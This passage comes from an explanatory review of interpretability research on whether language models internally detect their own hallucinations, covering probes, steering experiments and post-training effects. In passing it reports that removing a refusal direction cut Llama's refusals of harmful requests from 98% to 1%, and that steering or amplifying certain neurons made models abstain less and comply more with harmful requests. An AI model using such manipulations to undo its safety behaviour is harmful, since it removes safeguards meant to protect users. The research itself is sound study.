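Finally, they trained a classifier on these contributions to distinguish the words of false answers from those of correct answers and from all the surrounding text. The training penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values, which drives most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights, usually fewer than one in a thousand, are the H-Neurons (H for hallucination).

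The researchers tested the classifier on individual new answers. For the ordinary question sets, half of these answers were false. For comparison, they trained a second classifier on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the percentage of answers each classifier sorted correctly, with random neurons first and H-Neurons second.

| Model | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
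|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.7 / 78.4 | 59.4 / 75.5 | 80.9 / 91.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 61.1 / 81.0 | 52.8 / 69.5 | 57.4 / 86.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.0 / 76.9 | 56.0 / 71.0 | 56.9 / 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2 / 83.6 | 61.8 / 72.0 | 58.2 / 95.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1 / 70.1 | 52.9 / 66.0 | 50.6 / 43.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.4 / 82.7 | 66.9 / 74.3 | 69.6 / 96.7 |

In Gemma 3 27B, the H-Neurons reached 83.6% on TriviaQA and a handful of random neurons reached 65.2%, where chance is 50%. The random neurons therefore achieved about half of the H-Neurons' improvement over chance, which suggests that the information is spread widely through the model.

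The classifiers were trained only on general-knowledge questions but also worked on biomedical ones, with a smaller advantage over random neurons in the largest models. Most also worked on questions about things that do not exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, where the H-Neurons sorted 43.1% of answers correctly, worse than random neurons. Gao and colleagues describe their classifiers as robust across all these settings, but in this model the neurons that helped detect misremembered facts did not help detect invented ones.

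To find out when the signal forms, they applied the same classifiers, without retraining, to the base versions of the six models. The classifiers separated false from correct answers better than chance in every model and on all three question sets, with an AUROC above 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA. Post-training had also changed the weights of the H-Neurons less than those of most other neurons. So the signal predates post-training, which left it largely unchanged. These results are compatible with rerouting, which could happen in the parts of the model that respond to these neurons, but they aren't evidence for it.

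It is less clear what the signal means. When Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by factors of up to 3, the models generally became more willing to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, give up correct answers when a user objected, and help with harmful requests. They conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply. If so, the neurons' activity may predict false answers because it helps produce them. A developer could use such a signal to catch errors, but it would not be evidence that any part of the model represents the answer as false.

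### Whether these particular neurons are special

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, and detection still worked. The classifier for Gemma had an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA with nine neurons and 0.97 on biomedical questions with eight. Its AUROC was only 0.63 on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine.

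There was much less support for the claim that these particular neurons matter. If two neurons rise and fall together, a classifier that is penalised for every weight will keep one and drop the other, depending on chance variation in the data. Of the 22 neurons selected for Gemma across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron the classifier had left out. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the data and repeated the selection, two selections shared, on average, only 45% to 69% of the neurons that appeared in either. With a different penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original choices ranked at the top. No neuron was selected for all three datasets.

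Switching off the selected neurons also had little effect. Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, and MedGemma's on biomedical questions fell by 0.9 points. Both changes are statistically significant, but switching off neurons that cause false answers should, if anything, raise accuracy. One possible explanation is that the grading counted abstentions as errors, so a model that became more cautious would have lost points.

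These findings are compatible with the existence of a signal. A classifier trained on TriviaQA still had an AUROC of 0.87 on the biomedical questions and 0.72 on NQ-Open, even though selecting neurons separately on those datasets produced mostly different ones. The information lies in a pattern across many correlated neurons, of which the H-Neurons are a sample. This is promising for recognition, because training could connect the model's answers to any part of the pattern.

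The signal weakens as the task moves away from recalling facts. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained similar classifiers on five models in six domains, including law, finance, moral judgement and computer code. The average AUROC was 0.78 within a domain but only 0.56, barely above chance, across domains. They conclude that hallucination has no universal signature. However, their domains involve very different tasks. The finance task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence and the code task is to judge whether a program has a security flaw, and a mistake on either is not a made-up fact. The two sets of results are consistent if failures of recall partly share a signal but have little in common with other kinds of error.

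### Doubt that does not reach the text

A model without post-training shows what happens to such a signal when nothing connects it to the output. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 318 million weights entirely on Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early 20th century. The texts contain many ways of admitting ignorance, so the model had plenty of examples to learn from.

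The researchers wrote 92 descriptions of real historical events, 92 of invented ones, and 92 that added an invented detail to a real event, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination of 1057 and presenting the art of flying. They measured the model's perplexity on each description, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 31 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 31 equally likely tokens. Perplexity averaged 31.3 for real events, 74.7 for invented ones and 132.8 for mixed ones. The mixed descriptions presumably score highest because the famous name leads the model to expect something other than the invented detail.

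The model's text did not express matching doubt. Chen and colleagues counted phrases such as "I do not know" and "I have not heard" in its answers, and found them in 8.3% of answers on familiar subjects and 3.5% on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what real doubt would produce. This difference is only suggestive, because it comes from repeated snapshots of a single training run. It has a simple explanation, which is that officials in the source texts politely declare that "this foolish minister does not know" and then answer at length, so the model learned the phrase as a form of politeness. When a prompt described the envoy Zhang Qian presenting the art of flight at court, the model did not question the premise and continued that the emperor was greatly pleased.

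As training went on, the gap in perplexity between real and invented events widened, while the hedging rate stayed between about 2% and 8%. In repeat tests on seven English and Japanese models, perplexity separated real from invented events in all but the two smallest Japanese models. None of the seven hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions.

Perplexity is weaker evidence of an internal signal than a probe or a steering experiment. Chen and colleagues computed it from the model's output probabilities on text they had written themselves, so they were sorting statements from outside the model, like the mathematician in Kalai and colleagues' proof. A description of a true but unusual event would also have high perplexity. Chen and colleagues also argue that saying "I don't know" never emerges from language modelling alone and needs explicit training. But their largest model has 1.56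 billion weights, and Kadavath and colleagues got usable confidence estimates from much larger pretrained models by asking in the right format. The safer conclusion is that pretraining doesn't make a model express uncertainty without being asked.

The same gap between wording and internal state appears in comparisons of error-detection methods. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that, on the errors it classes as confabulations, methods that read internal states do best and methods that look for doubt in an answer's wording do worst, because those answers express none.

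### Readable and usable

A sceptic could cite Liu and colleagues' caution that a signal researchers can read is not necessarily one the model uses.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four models from different families on Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, some of them invented. A probe that read the activations before the answer began separated real from invented entities with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. Part of this comes from spelling, since a classifier that had only the letters of the name reached 0.79. Yet three of the four models, Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3, never abstained in 1,600 answers each, including 400 about invented entities. All three had been through post-training, but it had not taught them to abstain when an entity was unfamiliar.

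The fourth model, Gemma 4 12B, abstained in 246 of its 400 answers about invented entities. Brzezinka extracted a direction for familiarity from its activations and steered the model along it. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised abstentions on well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing towards "familiar" lowered abstentions on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies instead. Random directions of the same size produced garbled text and no abstentions. Brzezinka applied the push throughout each answer and tested the direction on the same athletes used to extract it, so the experiment shows that the direction can change whether Gemma abstains, but not how much Gemma normally relies on it.

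Gemma's abstentions depended on topic as well as familiarity. It abstained on 52% to 64% of answers about real people, depending on their profession, but on only 3% of those about cities. A model can evidently have both a signal of ignorance and a crude rule about topics.

The sceptic's objection is right about any given model at a given moment, but weaker as a claim about what training could achieve. Most of these probes compute weighted sums of activations, and the next layer of a language model begins by computing the same kind of sums. Modest changes to the weights could therefore connect a signal that such a probe can read to the model's answer. Fine-tuning apparently made this connection in Gemma 2, but it did not in Bielik, PLLuM or Qwen3. The objection is stronger for weak signals, since using them would help little in training, and for signals like the H-Neurons that may reflect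 something other than ignorance.

Set against the four tests of recognition, the studies compare as follows.

| Study | An outside probe can read the signal | Altering it changes behaviour | The model can report it | It holds for new topics and kinds of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | Yes | Yes, strongly | Slightly | Across four types of entity |
| Anthropic | Yes, in case studies | Yes, in case studies | Not tested | Not tested |
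| Gao and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but it changes compliance in general | Not tested | Mostly, with a failure in Llama 3.1 8B |
| Cavus and colleagues | Yes | Barely | Not tested | Partly, between sets of factual questions |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Yes, within a domain | Not tested | Not tested | Mostly not |
| Chen and colleagues | Only through output probabilities | Not tested | No | Not tested |
| Brzezinka | Yes | Yes, in the one model that abstains | Not tested | Steering tested on athletes only |

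No study passes all four. The evidence on reporting is the most limited, since only Ferrando and colleagues altered a signal and then asked the model about its own knowledge. After the change, Gemma 2 tended to say that it knew people it had never encountered. The signals shown to control abstention indicate only whether a name or topic is familiar, so they don't help when a model gives the wrong birthday for someone it recognises.

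## False answers that look like true ones from the inside

To catch a false statement about someone it recognises, a model needs a signal that differs between its true and false statements about familiar people. Several studies suggest that this signal is often weak or missing.

### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

Barack Obama was born in Honolulu but spent much of his career in Chicago, and a great deal of text mentions him and Chicago together. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is drawing on a real association to make a false statement. If it completes the same sentence about an unknown Brenda Johnston with "Portland", it probably has no association to draw on. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) call the first kind of error an associated hallucination and the second an unassociated hallucination.

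The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 answered 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, each phrased as a sentence to finish, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". It got 3,506 right and 8,787 wrong.

To sort the false answers, the researchers tested how much each one depended on the person's name. The model produces its answer at the last token of the sentence, and attention is the main route by which information about the person gets there. They blocked attention from the name and measured how far the probabilities of the next token shifted, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

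JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

P is the set of probabilities before blocking and Q the set after it. KL(P‖M) is the sum of p × log₂(p/m) over all tokens. The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if the two sets don't overlap. Suppose there are only two possible answers. If blocking moves their probabilities from 90% and 10% to 50% each, the divergence is about 0.15. If it moves them only to 85% and 15%, the divergence is about 0.004, which means the model was hardly using the name.

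Cheang and colleagues labelled a false answer "associated" if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Of Llama 3's false answers, 1,406 (16%) were associated and 7,381 were unassociated. Mistral 7B, the other model they tested, gave similar numbers.

Associated hallucinations are more common in answers about well-known people, whom users are likely to ask about. For the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of Llama 3's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. For those with the most views, the figures were 34% and 14%, so nearly three in ten false answers about well-known people came from a real association.

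### Why probes catch one kind and miss the other

When a model recalls a fact about a person, its early layers build up information at the name, its middle layers copy this to the last token, and its later layers extract the answer. Cheang and colleagues found that associated hallucinations go through the same steps as correct answers, with about the same strength at each. In unassociated hallucinations, the activations at the name are weaker and less information reaches the last token.

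The researchers compared the activations at the last token using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. At layer 25, the average similarity was about 0.5 between two unassociated hallucinations, but only about 0.2 between two correct answers or two associated hallucinations. When little information comes from the name, the activations mostly reflect the wording of the question, which is the same for everyone, and a probe can learn to detect that state. In an associated hallucination, the activations carry information about a particular person, just as they do in a correct answer.

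Some of this resemblance follows from the labelling, which selected false answers that depend on the name as much as a typical correct answer does. The researchers therefore also disrupted the activations at the name and at the last token, which the labelling had not used. The disruption affected associated hallucinations and correct answers to a similar degree.

They then tested how well five signals separated each kind of hallucination from correct answers in Llama 3. The table gives AUROC.

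| Signal | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Answer probability and popularity are no better than chance at distinguishing associated hallucinations from correct answers. The probes do a little better, so the activations contain some information about these errors, but too little to be of much use. At every reported cut-off, the best probe flagged associated hallucinations less than twice as often as correct answers. The worked example with a penalty of 3 required a ratio of three to one on famous subjects.

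Even if Llama 3 had detected all 7,381 unassociated hallucinations and withheld them, 1,406 of its remaining 4,912 answers, or 29%, would still have been false.

### What refusal training could teach

Cheang and colleagues next fine-tuned the models to decline to answer some questions. One training set paired 1,000 unassociated hallucinations with stock refusals and kept 1,000 correct answers unchanged. The other used associated hallucinations instead of unassociated ones. They tested each trained model on 200 new questions of each type.

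After training on unassociated hallucinations, Llama 3 refused 82% of new questions of that type. But it refused questions that had led to associated hallucinations about as often (28%) as questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%). Training on associated hallucinations helped little, since Llama 3 then refused only 33% of new questions of that type.

This study provides the most direct link yet between what a model represents and what training can teach it. Most studies either read a model's activations or train the model to abstain, but this one did both with the same categories of error. Training worked on the categories where a probe could separate false answers from correct ones, and largely failed on the others. Both versions of the training used the same number of examples and the same target behaviour, so neither of these factors explains the difference.

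The 82% is weaker evidence that training produced recognition. It could reflect rerouting, but a crude rule of refusing questions about obscure people would produce many of the same refusals, because a person's popularity alone separates unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87. Steering the trained model would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not do this.

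The 33% doesn't prove that training can't create the missing signal. The models saw each example once, and training adjusted only small matrices added to the original weights. A larger model or longer training might do better. The questions were also short and covered only four kinds of fact. The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. It is an average, so some correct answers must fall below it, and a different threshold would have moved some errors from one category to the other.

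A controlled experiment in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. The researchers invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as birth city and employer, and trained small models on descriptions of half of them. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the researchers drew the attribute at random. By raising ρ, they could strengthen false associations while holding everything else fixed.

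At ρ = 0, some methods detected hallucinations well, but all of them, including probes, got worse as ρ rose. The researchers also fine-tuned models to reply "I don't know" about people who were not in the training text. These people's names came from the same distribution as known people's names, so the models could not learn to abstain on unusual names. As ρ rose, the models abstained less often on new unknown people and recalled fewer facts about known ones. Models with a billion weights did no better than models with 100 million.

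For models in wider use, Wang and colleagues had to estimate the strength of an association from how often the names in a question and its answer appear in the same Wikipedia article. On the SimpleQA questions with the most overlap, most detection methods did barely better than chance on the two openly available models tested. As the overlap increased, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave their own answers higher confidence ratings and repeated them more consistently. These results are only correlational, and questions with high overlap may differ in other ways.

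### Calibration and discrimination

In the invented population, when ρ = 0.9, a guess based on the surname is right about nine times in ten. A model can reasonably report 90% confidence in every such guess, because that matches its average accuracy, but it has no way to identify which guesses are wrong.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its average rate of correct answers. Discrimination is how well that confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Yona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. A user who accepts only answers above 50% confidence accepts every answer, including all the errors, while one who requires 70% gets no answers. The crude rule in the worked example was also perfectly calibrated,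 so good calibration is weak evidence that a model recognises its own hallucinations.

### The cost of abstention

A model with poor discrimination cannot withhold its false answers without also withholding correct ones. Yona and colleagues estimate how many correct answers are lost this way in a simulation of 25,000 answers, a quarter of them false. Confidence tends to be higher for correct answers, but the two groups overlap. The share of false answers above a confidence cut-off t is (1 − t)^1.3, and the share of correct answers below it is t^1.8, which gives an AUROC of 0.71. They then adjust the scores to make calibration almost perfect, so that poor calibration cannot explain their result.

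To reduce its errors from 25% to 5% of all questions, the model has to withhold four-fifths of its false answers. This means (1 − t)^1.3 must equal 0.2, so the cut-off t is about 0.71. At that cut-off, the model also withholds 0.71^1.8, or about 54%, of its correct answers. The simulation gave 52%. At an AUROC of 0.85, the model loses about 28% of its correct answers, and the loss falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

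The table applies these losses to 100 questions and adds the scores for an error penalty L of 1 or 3.

| Policy | Correct | False | Abstained | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 75 | 25 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Cut errors to 5, AUROC 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 59 | 31 | 21 |
| Cut errors to 5, AUROC 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 41 | 49 | 39 |
| Perfect discrimination | 75 | 0 | 25 | 75 | 75 |

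With an AUROC of 0.71, the model abstains on 59 questions and answers 5 of the other 41 (12%) falsely. With a penalty of 1 for each false answer, it would score more by answering everything, but with a penalty of 3, abstaining is worthwhile even with this poor signal.

The arithmetic holds for any confidence signal with this much overlap, although the exact losses depend on the shape of the two curves as well as the AUROC. Published results cited by Yona and colleagues also support the choice of 0.71 to 0.85. Most fall between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions, and they include an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks.

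They also conjecture, more broadly, that models may fundamentally lack the power to separate truths from errors. They point out that none of the leading models on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, combines many correct answers with few false ones. But that pattern could also come from training that never rewarded models for telling truths from errors. Some probes have also scored higher, such as the one that reached an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated hallucinations in Llama 3. When Cheang and colleagues mixed both kinds of hallucination, the AUROC fell to about 0.8. A typical score may therefore average errors that are easy to detect with errors that are nearly undetectable, and the number of correct answers lost to abstention would depend on the mix.

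### Faithful uncertainty

Yona and colleagues propose a different goal, called faithful uncertainty. The doubt a model expresses should match its internal uncertainty, whether or not that uncertainty is accurate. On this view, a false answer with a suitable warning is a hypothesis for the user to check, and only a confident error counts as a hallucination.

They measure a model's internal confidence by asking the same question repeatedly:

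confidence in an answer = 1 − (share of repeated answers that contradict it)

They measure its decisiveness as the probability that a reader, going only by the wording, would give to the answer being true. Then

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

DeepSeek-V3 gave a different birthday for Adam Kalai each time it was asked. If every repeated answer contradicts "3 July", the model's confidence in that date is 0. Faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between this confidence and how likely the model's wording makes the date seem to a reader. If the model states the date flatly and the reader thinks it 95% likely, faithfulness is 0.05. If the model adds that the date is a pure guess and the reader's estimate drops to 5%, faithfulness rises to 0.95, although the date is still wrong. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a version of this measure where 0.5 means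 that wording is unrelated to confidence.

The proposal avoids losing answers to abstention, since the model still gives its uncertain answers but marks them as uncertain. It is also easier to achieve in principle, because how much a model's answers vary depends only on the model, while knowing whether a birthday is right requires facts about the world. A model that answers only once still has to predict that variation, and some researchers are trying to train models to do so.

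Even a perfectly faithful model would fail to recognise many of its own hallucinations. Associated hallucinations tend to recur when a model gets the same question again. Cheang and colleagues used the agreement between five answers to detect hallucinations in Llama 3, and got an AUROC of 0.84 for unassociated hallucinations but only 0.62 for associated ones. A faithful model would state many associated hallucinations plainly, because it would have no doubt to report. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and expect that only more knowledge would remove them.

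### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

Some confident errors occur even when the model can produce the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six but then got wrong when the request was reworded. They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the next most likely token, and how much the meaning of repeated answers varied. Depending on the model and measure, 10% to 40% of the false answers had certainty above the cut-off that best separated correct answers from false ones.

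Training models to follow instructions seemed to make this worse. About 20% of these errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral 7B, and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. The certainty of errors was as high in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 as in the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly higher.

The early prompts included deliberate typing errors and a story about a weak student, so the mistakes might have been a reaction to odd requests. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, also used ordinary instructions. Llama 3.1 correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and meticulously accurate. Across all the prompts, models gave wrong answers to 4% to 14% of the questions they had reliably answered correctly. With ordinary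 wording, 9% to 43% of these errors were confident. Such confident errors therefore affect at most about one in twenty of the questions a model can answer, but a confidence threshold lets them through.

A model can be confident in a false answer while its activations still differ from those for a true one. Simhi and colleagues found that probes on the activations detected more of these confident errors than methods based on certainty did. A probe trained on one style of prompt also worked almost as well on others. Raising the share of confident errors in a probe's training data to 65% helped it detect slightly more of them, though it still missed many. So for some errors, the activations contain a signal of the error that the output probabilities lack, and training could in principle teach the model to use that signal when it answers.

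These errors may be easier to detect than associated hallucinations because the model has the right answer available. Steering the model towards activations typical of correct answers fixed 13% to 21% of errors on questions it could answer, but only 5% to 7% on questions it always got wrong. Cheang and colleagues did not test whether their models could produce the right answer with different wording, so the overlap between the two categories is unknown.

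Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined what happens to a right answer that a model doesn't give. They studied the first token of the answer, since a model that begins with the wrong name rarely recovers. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token a score, and the right token wins only if this margin is positive:

margin = score of the right token − score of its strongest rival

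They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights on PopQA, a set of questions about people, books and other subjects. When a model chose the wrong first token, they checked whether its middle layers favoured the right one over first tokens from answers to other questions of the same type. According to a trained probe, the layers favoured the right token in 27% to 31% of failures, compared with 10% to 15% for a control probe trained on random labels. Two other ways of reading the layers gave figures between 23% and 43%, but all three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures.

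The researchers then raised the right token's support in the final activations to the level typical of successful answers. This made the model choose that token in 83% to 92% of failures, but the full answer was correct in only 30% to 38%. They also moved activations from a wording of a question that worked into a wording of the same question that failed. This usually restored the right first token, while activations from a different question almost never did.

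Ruscio and Thompson had to know the right answer already to find it in the activations and strengthen it. A model that is answering has several candidate answers and no label on the right one, so the presence of the right answer inside the model is not by itself a signal that the chosen answer is false. Failures in which the right answer could be read from the activations were also no easier to repair than the rest.

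### Whether better methods would find the missing signal

The signal may exist, and these studies may have used tools too simple to find it. Yona and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but doubt that a single representation of truth covers every rare fact.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) gives the reply some support. It reports that instructing a model to assess correctness changes the directions that separate true from false statements, and can help probes transfer to factual recall. A model may compute more about the truth of a claim when judging it than when producing it. If so, a probe on ordinary answers would underestimate what the model could work out.

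Other results are less encouraging. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), which studies models' own free-form answers, describes transfer between datasets as challenging. It also cites work in which a linear probe matched more complex ones, so more powerful classifiers may not help much. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) answers the question in its title with "Mostly Not". *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) found that several measures based on activations and attention work better on severe errors than on mild ones, and that the best measure varies by subject. On severe errors, the highest AUROC was 0.92 in mathematics, 0.75 in history and 0.65 in counting.

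Larger models might have clearer signals of correctness. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), the AUROC of probes for correctness rose from 0.80 to 0.84 between two sizes of GPT-2, and from 0.94 to 0.95 between a 7-billion-weight Qwen model and a newer one with 14 billion. However, these tests did not use the models' own free-form answers, where a false statement is one that the model found likely. Size did not help in the experiments of Wang and colleagues or Simhi and colleagues, though their largest models were far smaller than today's leading models. Whether associated hallucinations are easier to detect in today's leading models remains untested.

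Writing out intermediate reasoning steps before answering gives a model another chance to notice a problem. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) used a separate model with web search to check the facts in such steps. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the attempts with no false facts in their steps ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one. False facts in the steps are therefore evidence that the answer may be wrong, but the checker could look facts up, and the reasoning model had continued after its own false steps. Yona and colleagues cite findings that reasoning models express their confidence better than other models but hallucinate more, so reasoning may improve the reporting of doubt without removing confident errors.

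The strongest reply comes from changing the model's question rather than its activations. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked a model which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with the act All-Stars. The second condition rules out Clapton, but the model chose him anyway, perhaps because it links the record label more strongly to him. To test whether such links can cause errors, they trained three models further on facts about invented people, varying how often each fact appeared. The more often a fact about one person appeared in training, the more the model favoured that person when the fact came up, even if it was equally true of someone else.

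Their detection method finds the phrase that most influenced the model's choice, removes it, and asks the question again. If the original answer was wrong, removing the misleading phrase often moves the model towards the other candidate, whereas if the answer was right, the model usually becomes undecided. On questions where the model has the relevant facts, the method separated false answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.91, far above that of Cheang and colleagues' probes on associated hallucinations.

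So an error caused by an association can leave evidence in how the model responds to a changed question, even when its activations on the original question look normal. Tong and colleagues don't expect this to work when the model has learned a falsehood as a fact, and they recommend checking outside sources in those cases. Their method also needs several runs and two candidate answers to compare, neither of which a user provides by asking for someone's birthday.

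## What post-training changes inside the model

Cheang and colleagues found that refusal training worked on errors that a probe could already detect, but they did not examine the trained models' activations to see what had changed. Other researchers have compared models' internals before and after post-training, though much of this work concerns training with other aims, such as reducing toxic language. The company Goodfire ran the closest test of training against hallucination.

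### Bypassing toxic language

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 Medium, a small model from OpenAI, to produce less toxic text. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of continuations of the same text, one preferred and one rejected. It minimises

−log σ(β × [log(p₊/q₊) − log(p₋/q₋)])

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the model being trained gives to the preferred and rejected continuations, and q₊ and q₋ are the original model's probabilities for the same continuations. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred continuation gains probability relative to the rejected one. After training on pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations, the model's average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from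 0.453 to 0.208.

The researchers had already found neurons in the original model that promote insults and obscenities. Each fires only when the activations reaching it point in a direction it responds to. DPO hardly changed these neurons. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the activations out of the range where the neurons fire. When the researchers made seven of these neurons respond ten times more strongly to their input, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO.

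The toxic neurons explain only part of DPO's effect. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took four models from before DPO and set the 256 most toxic neurons in each to their average activity after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral 7B and about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The rest came from small shifts in neurons throughout the model, slightly more than half of which moved the activations away from toxicity.

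Both studies suggest that the training changed only the model's output. Adding nearly the same offset for every prompt can lower toxicity even if the model doesn't detect that a particular sentence is about to turn toxic. The equivalent for hallucination would be a general shift towards caution, which would suppress correct answers as well as false ones.

The comparison is limited because neither study tested whether the trained models could recognise their own toxic text. Toxicity also depends largely on word choice, so a model can avoid it by making certain words less likely. A false birthday uses the same kinds of words as a true one, so such a bypass would be much less effective against it.

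### Truth and refusal after general post-training

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for internal directions related to truth. They compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with versions only fine-tuned on examples, and with the instruct versions, which have gone through every stage of post-training.

They gave each model four labelled statements, two true and two false, and then asked it to label a new one TRUE or FALSE, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt. As in the toy case, the truth direction was the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. In Llama, the directions from all three versions had high cosine similarity with one another.

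The base model's direction also worked as a probe on the instruct model. It correctly classified 95.9% of statements about cities, a topic left out when computing the direction, compared with 94.7% for the instruct model's own direction. Across six topics, the two probes' accuracy differed by at most four percentage points.

Du and colleagues then tested whether the direction affects the answer, by adding it to the activations for false statements and subtracting it for true ones. For false statements they measured

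effect = (D after steering − D before steering) / (1 − D before steering)

where D is the average probability of TRUE minus the average probability of FALSE. An effect of 1 means that the model has become certain the false statements are true. If D rises from −0.8 to 0.64, for example, the effect is 1.44/1.8, or 0.8. Steering the instruct model with its own direction had an effect of 0.62 to 0.88, depending on the topic. Using the base model's direction instead changed this by at most 0.04.

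The refusal direction was less stable. The researchers computed it the same way, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then removed it from the activations for new harmful requests and added it to those for new harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of requests that the instruct version of Llama refused.

| Source of the refusal direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
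|---|---|---|
| No steering | 98 | 0 |
| Instruct model | 1 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned model | 36 | 98 |
| Base model | 95 | 8 |

The instruct model's own refusal direction controls its refusals almost completely, while the base model's has little effect. This suggests that post-training created a new representation, although the base model already had some basis for refusing. It refused 21% of harmful requests, and adding its refusal direction to the fine-tuned model made that model refuse 85% of harmless ones.

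The results show no sign that post-training created a new representation of truth or rerouted an existing one. Steering already had an effect of 0.61 to 0.83 in the base model, so the truth direction influenced its TRUE and FALSE answers before post-training. Post-training preserved both the truth signal and its connection to this kind of answer.

None of this training was aimed specifically at hallucination. The post-training had many purposes, the statements were simple ones that researchers had written, and the refusals were of harmful requests, such as one for instructions to make explosives. A model may use a different mechanism to decline questions it can't answer. Still, the results suggest that the outcomes could combine, with post-training forming a new direction for declining to answer and making it respond to an older signal of ignorance. For recognition, that would count as rerouting.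 It would also fit the finding that a direction from Gemma 2's base model helps control the chat model's abstentions.

Another experiment by Du and colleagues suggests that post-training does form some new representations. They copied activations from a true statement into a model that was processing a false one, to see whether its answer would change to TRUE. Activations copied from the base model into a post-trained one almost always changed the answer, but activations copied from a post-trained model into the base model often didn't. The researchers conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and adds new ones that the base model can't use. A probe fitted only to the base model could easily miss the new ones.

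### Rewards from a frozen copy

Goodfire's experiment was aimed directly at hallucination. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B using rewards computed from activations. The prompts asked for long factual answers on subjects such as history, medicine and law. The procedure has four steps:

1. A probe finds each checkable claim in the answer.
2. A second probe estimates the probability that the claim is false, and flags it if this is at least 0.7.
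3. The model is shown the flagged claim in a separate context. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short passage that does so.
4. Another probe scores the passage. There is one such probe for retractions and one for corrections, and the training program makes high-scoring passages more likely.

The researchers fitted these probes using labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model that could search the web, so knowledge from outside Gemma 3 enters the training through the probes. They put the cost of scoring the first 300 training steps at about $3,800 with the fitted probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini and its web searches.

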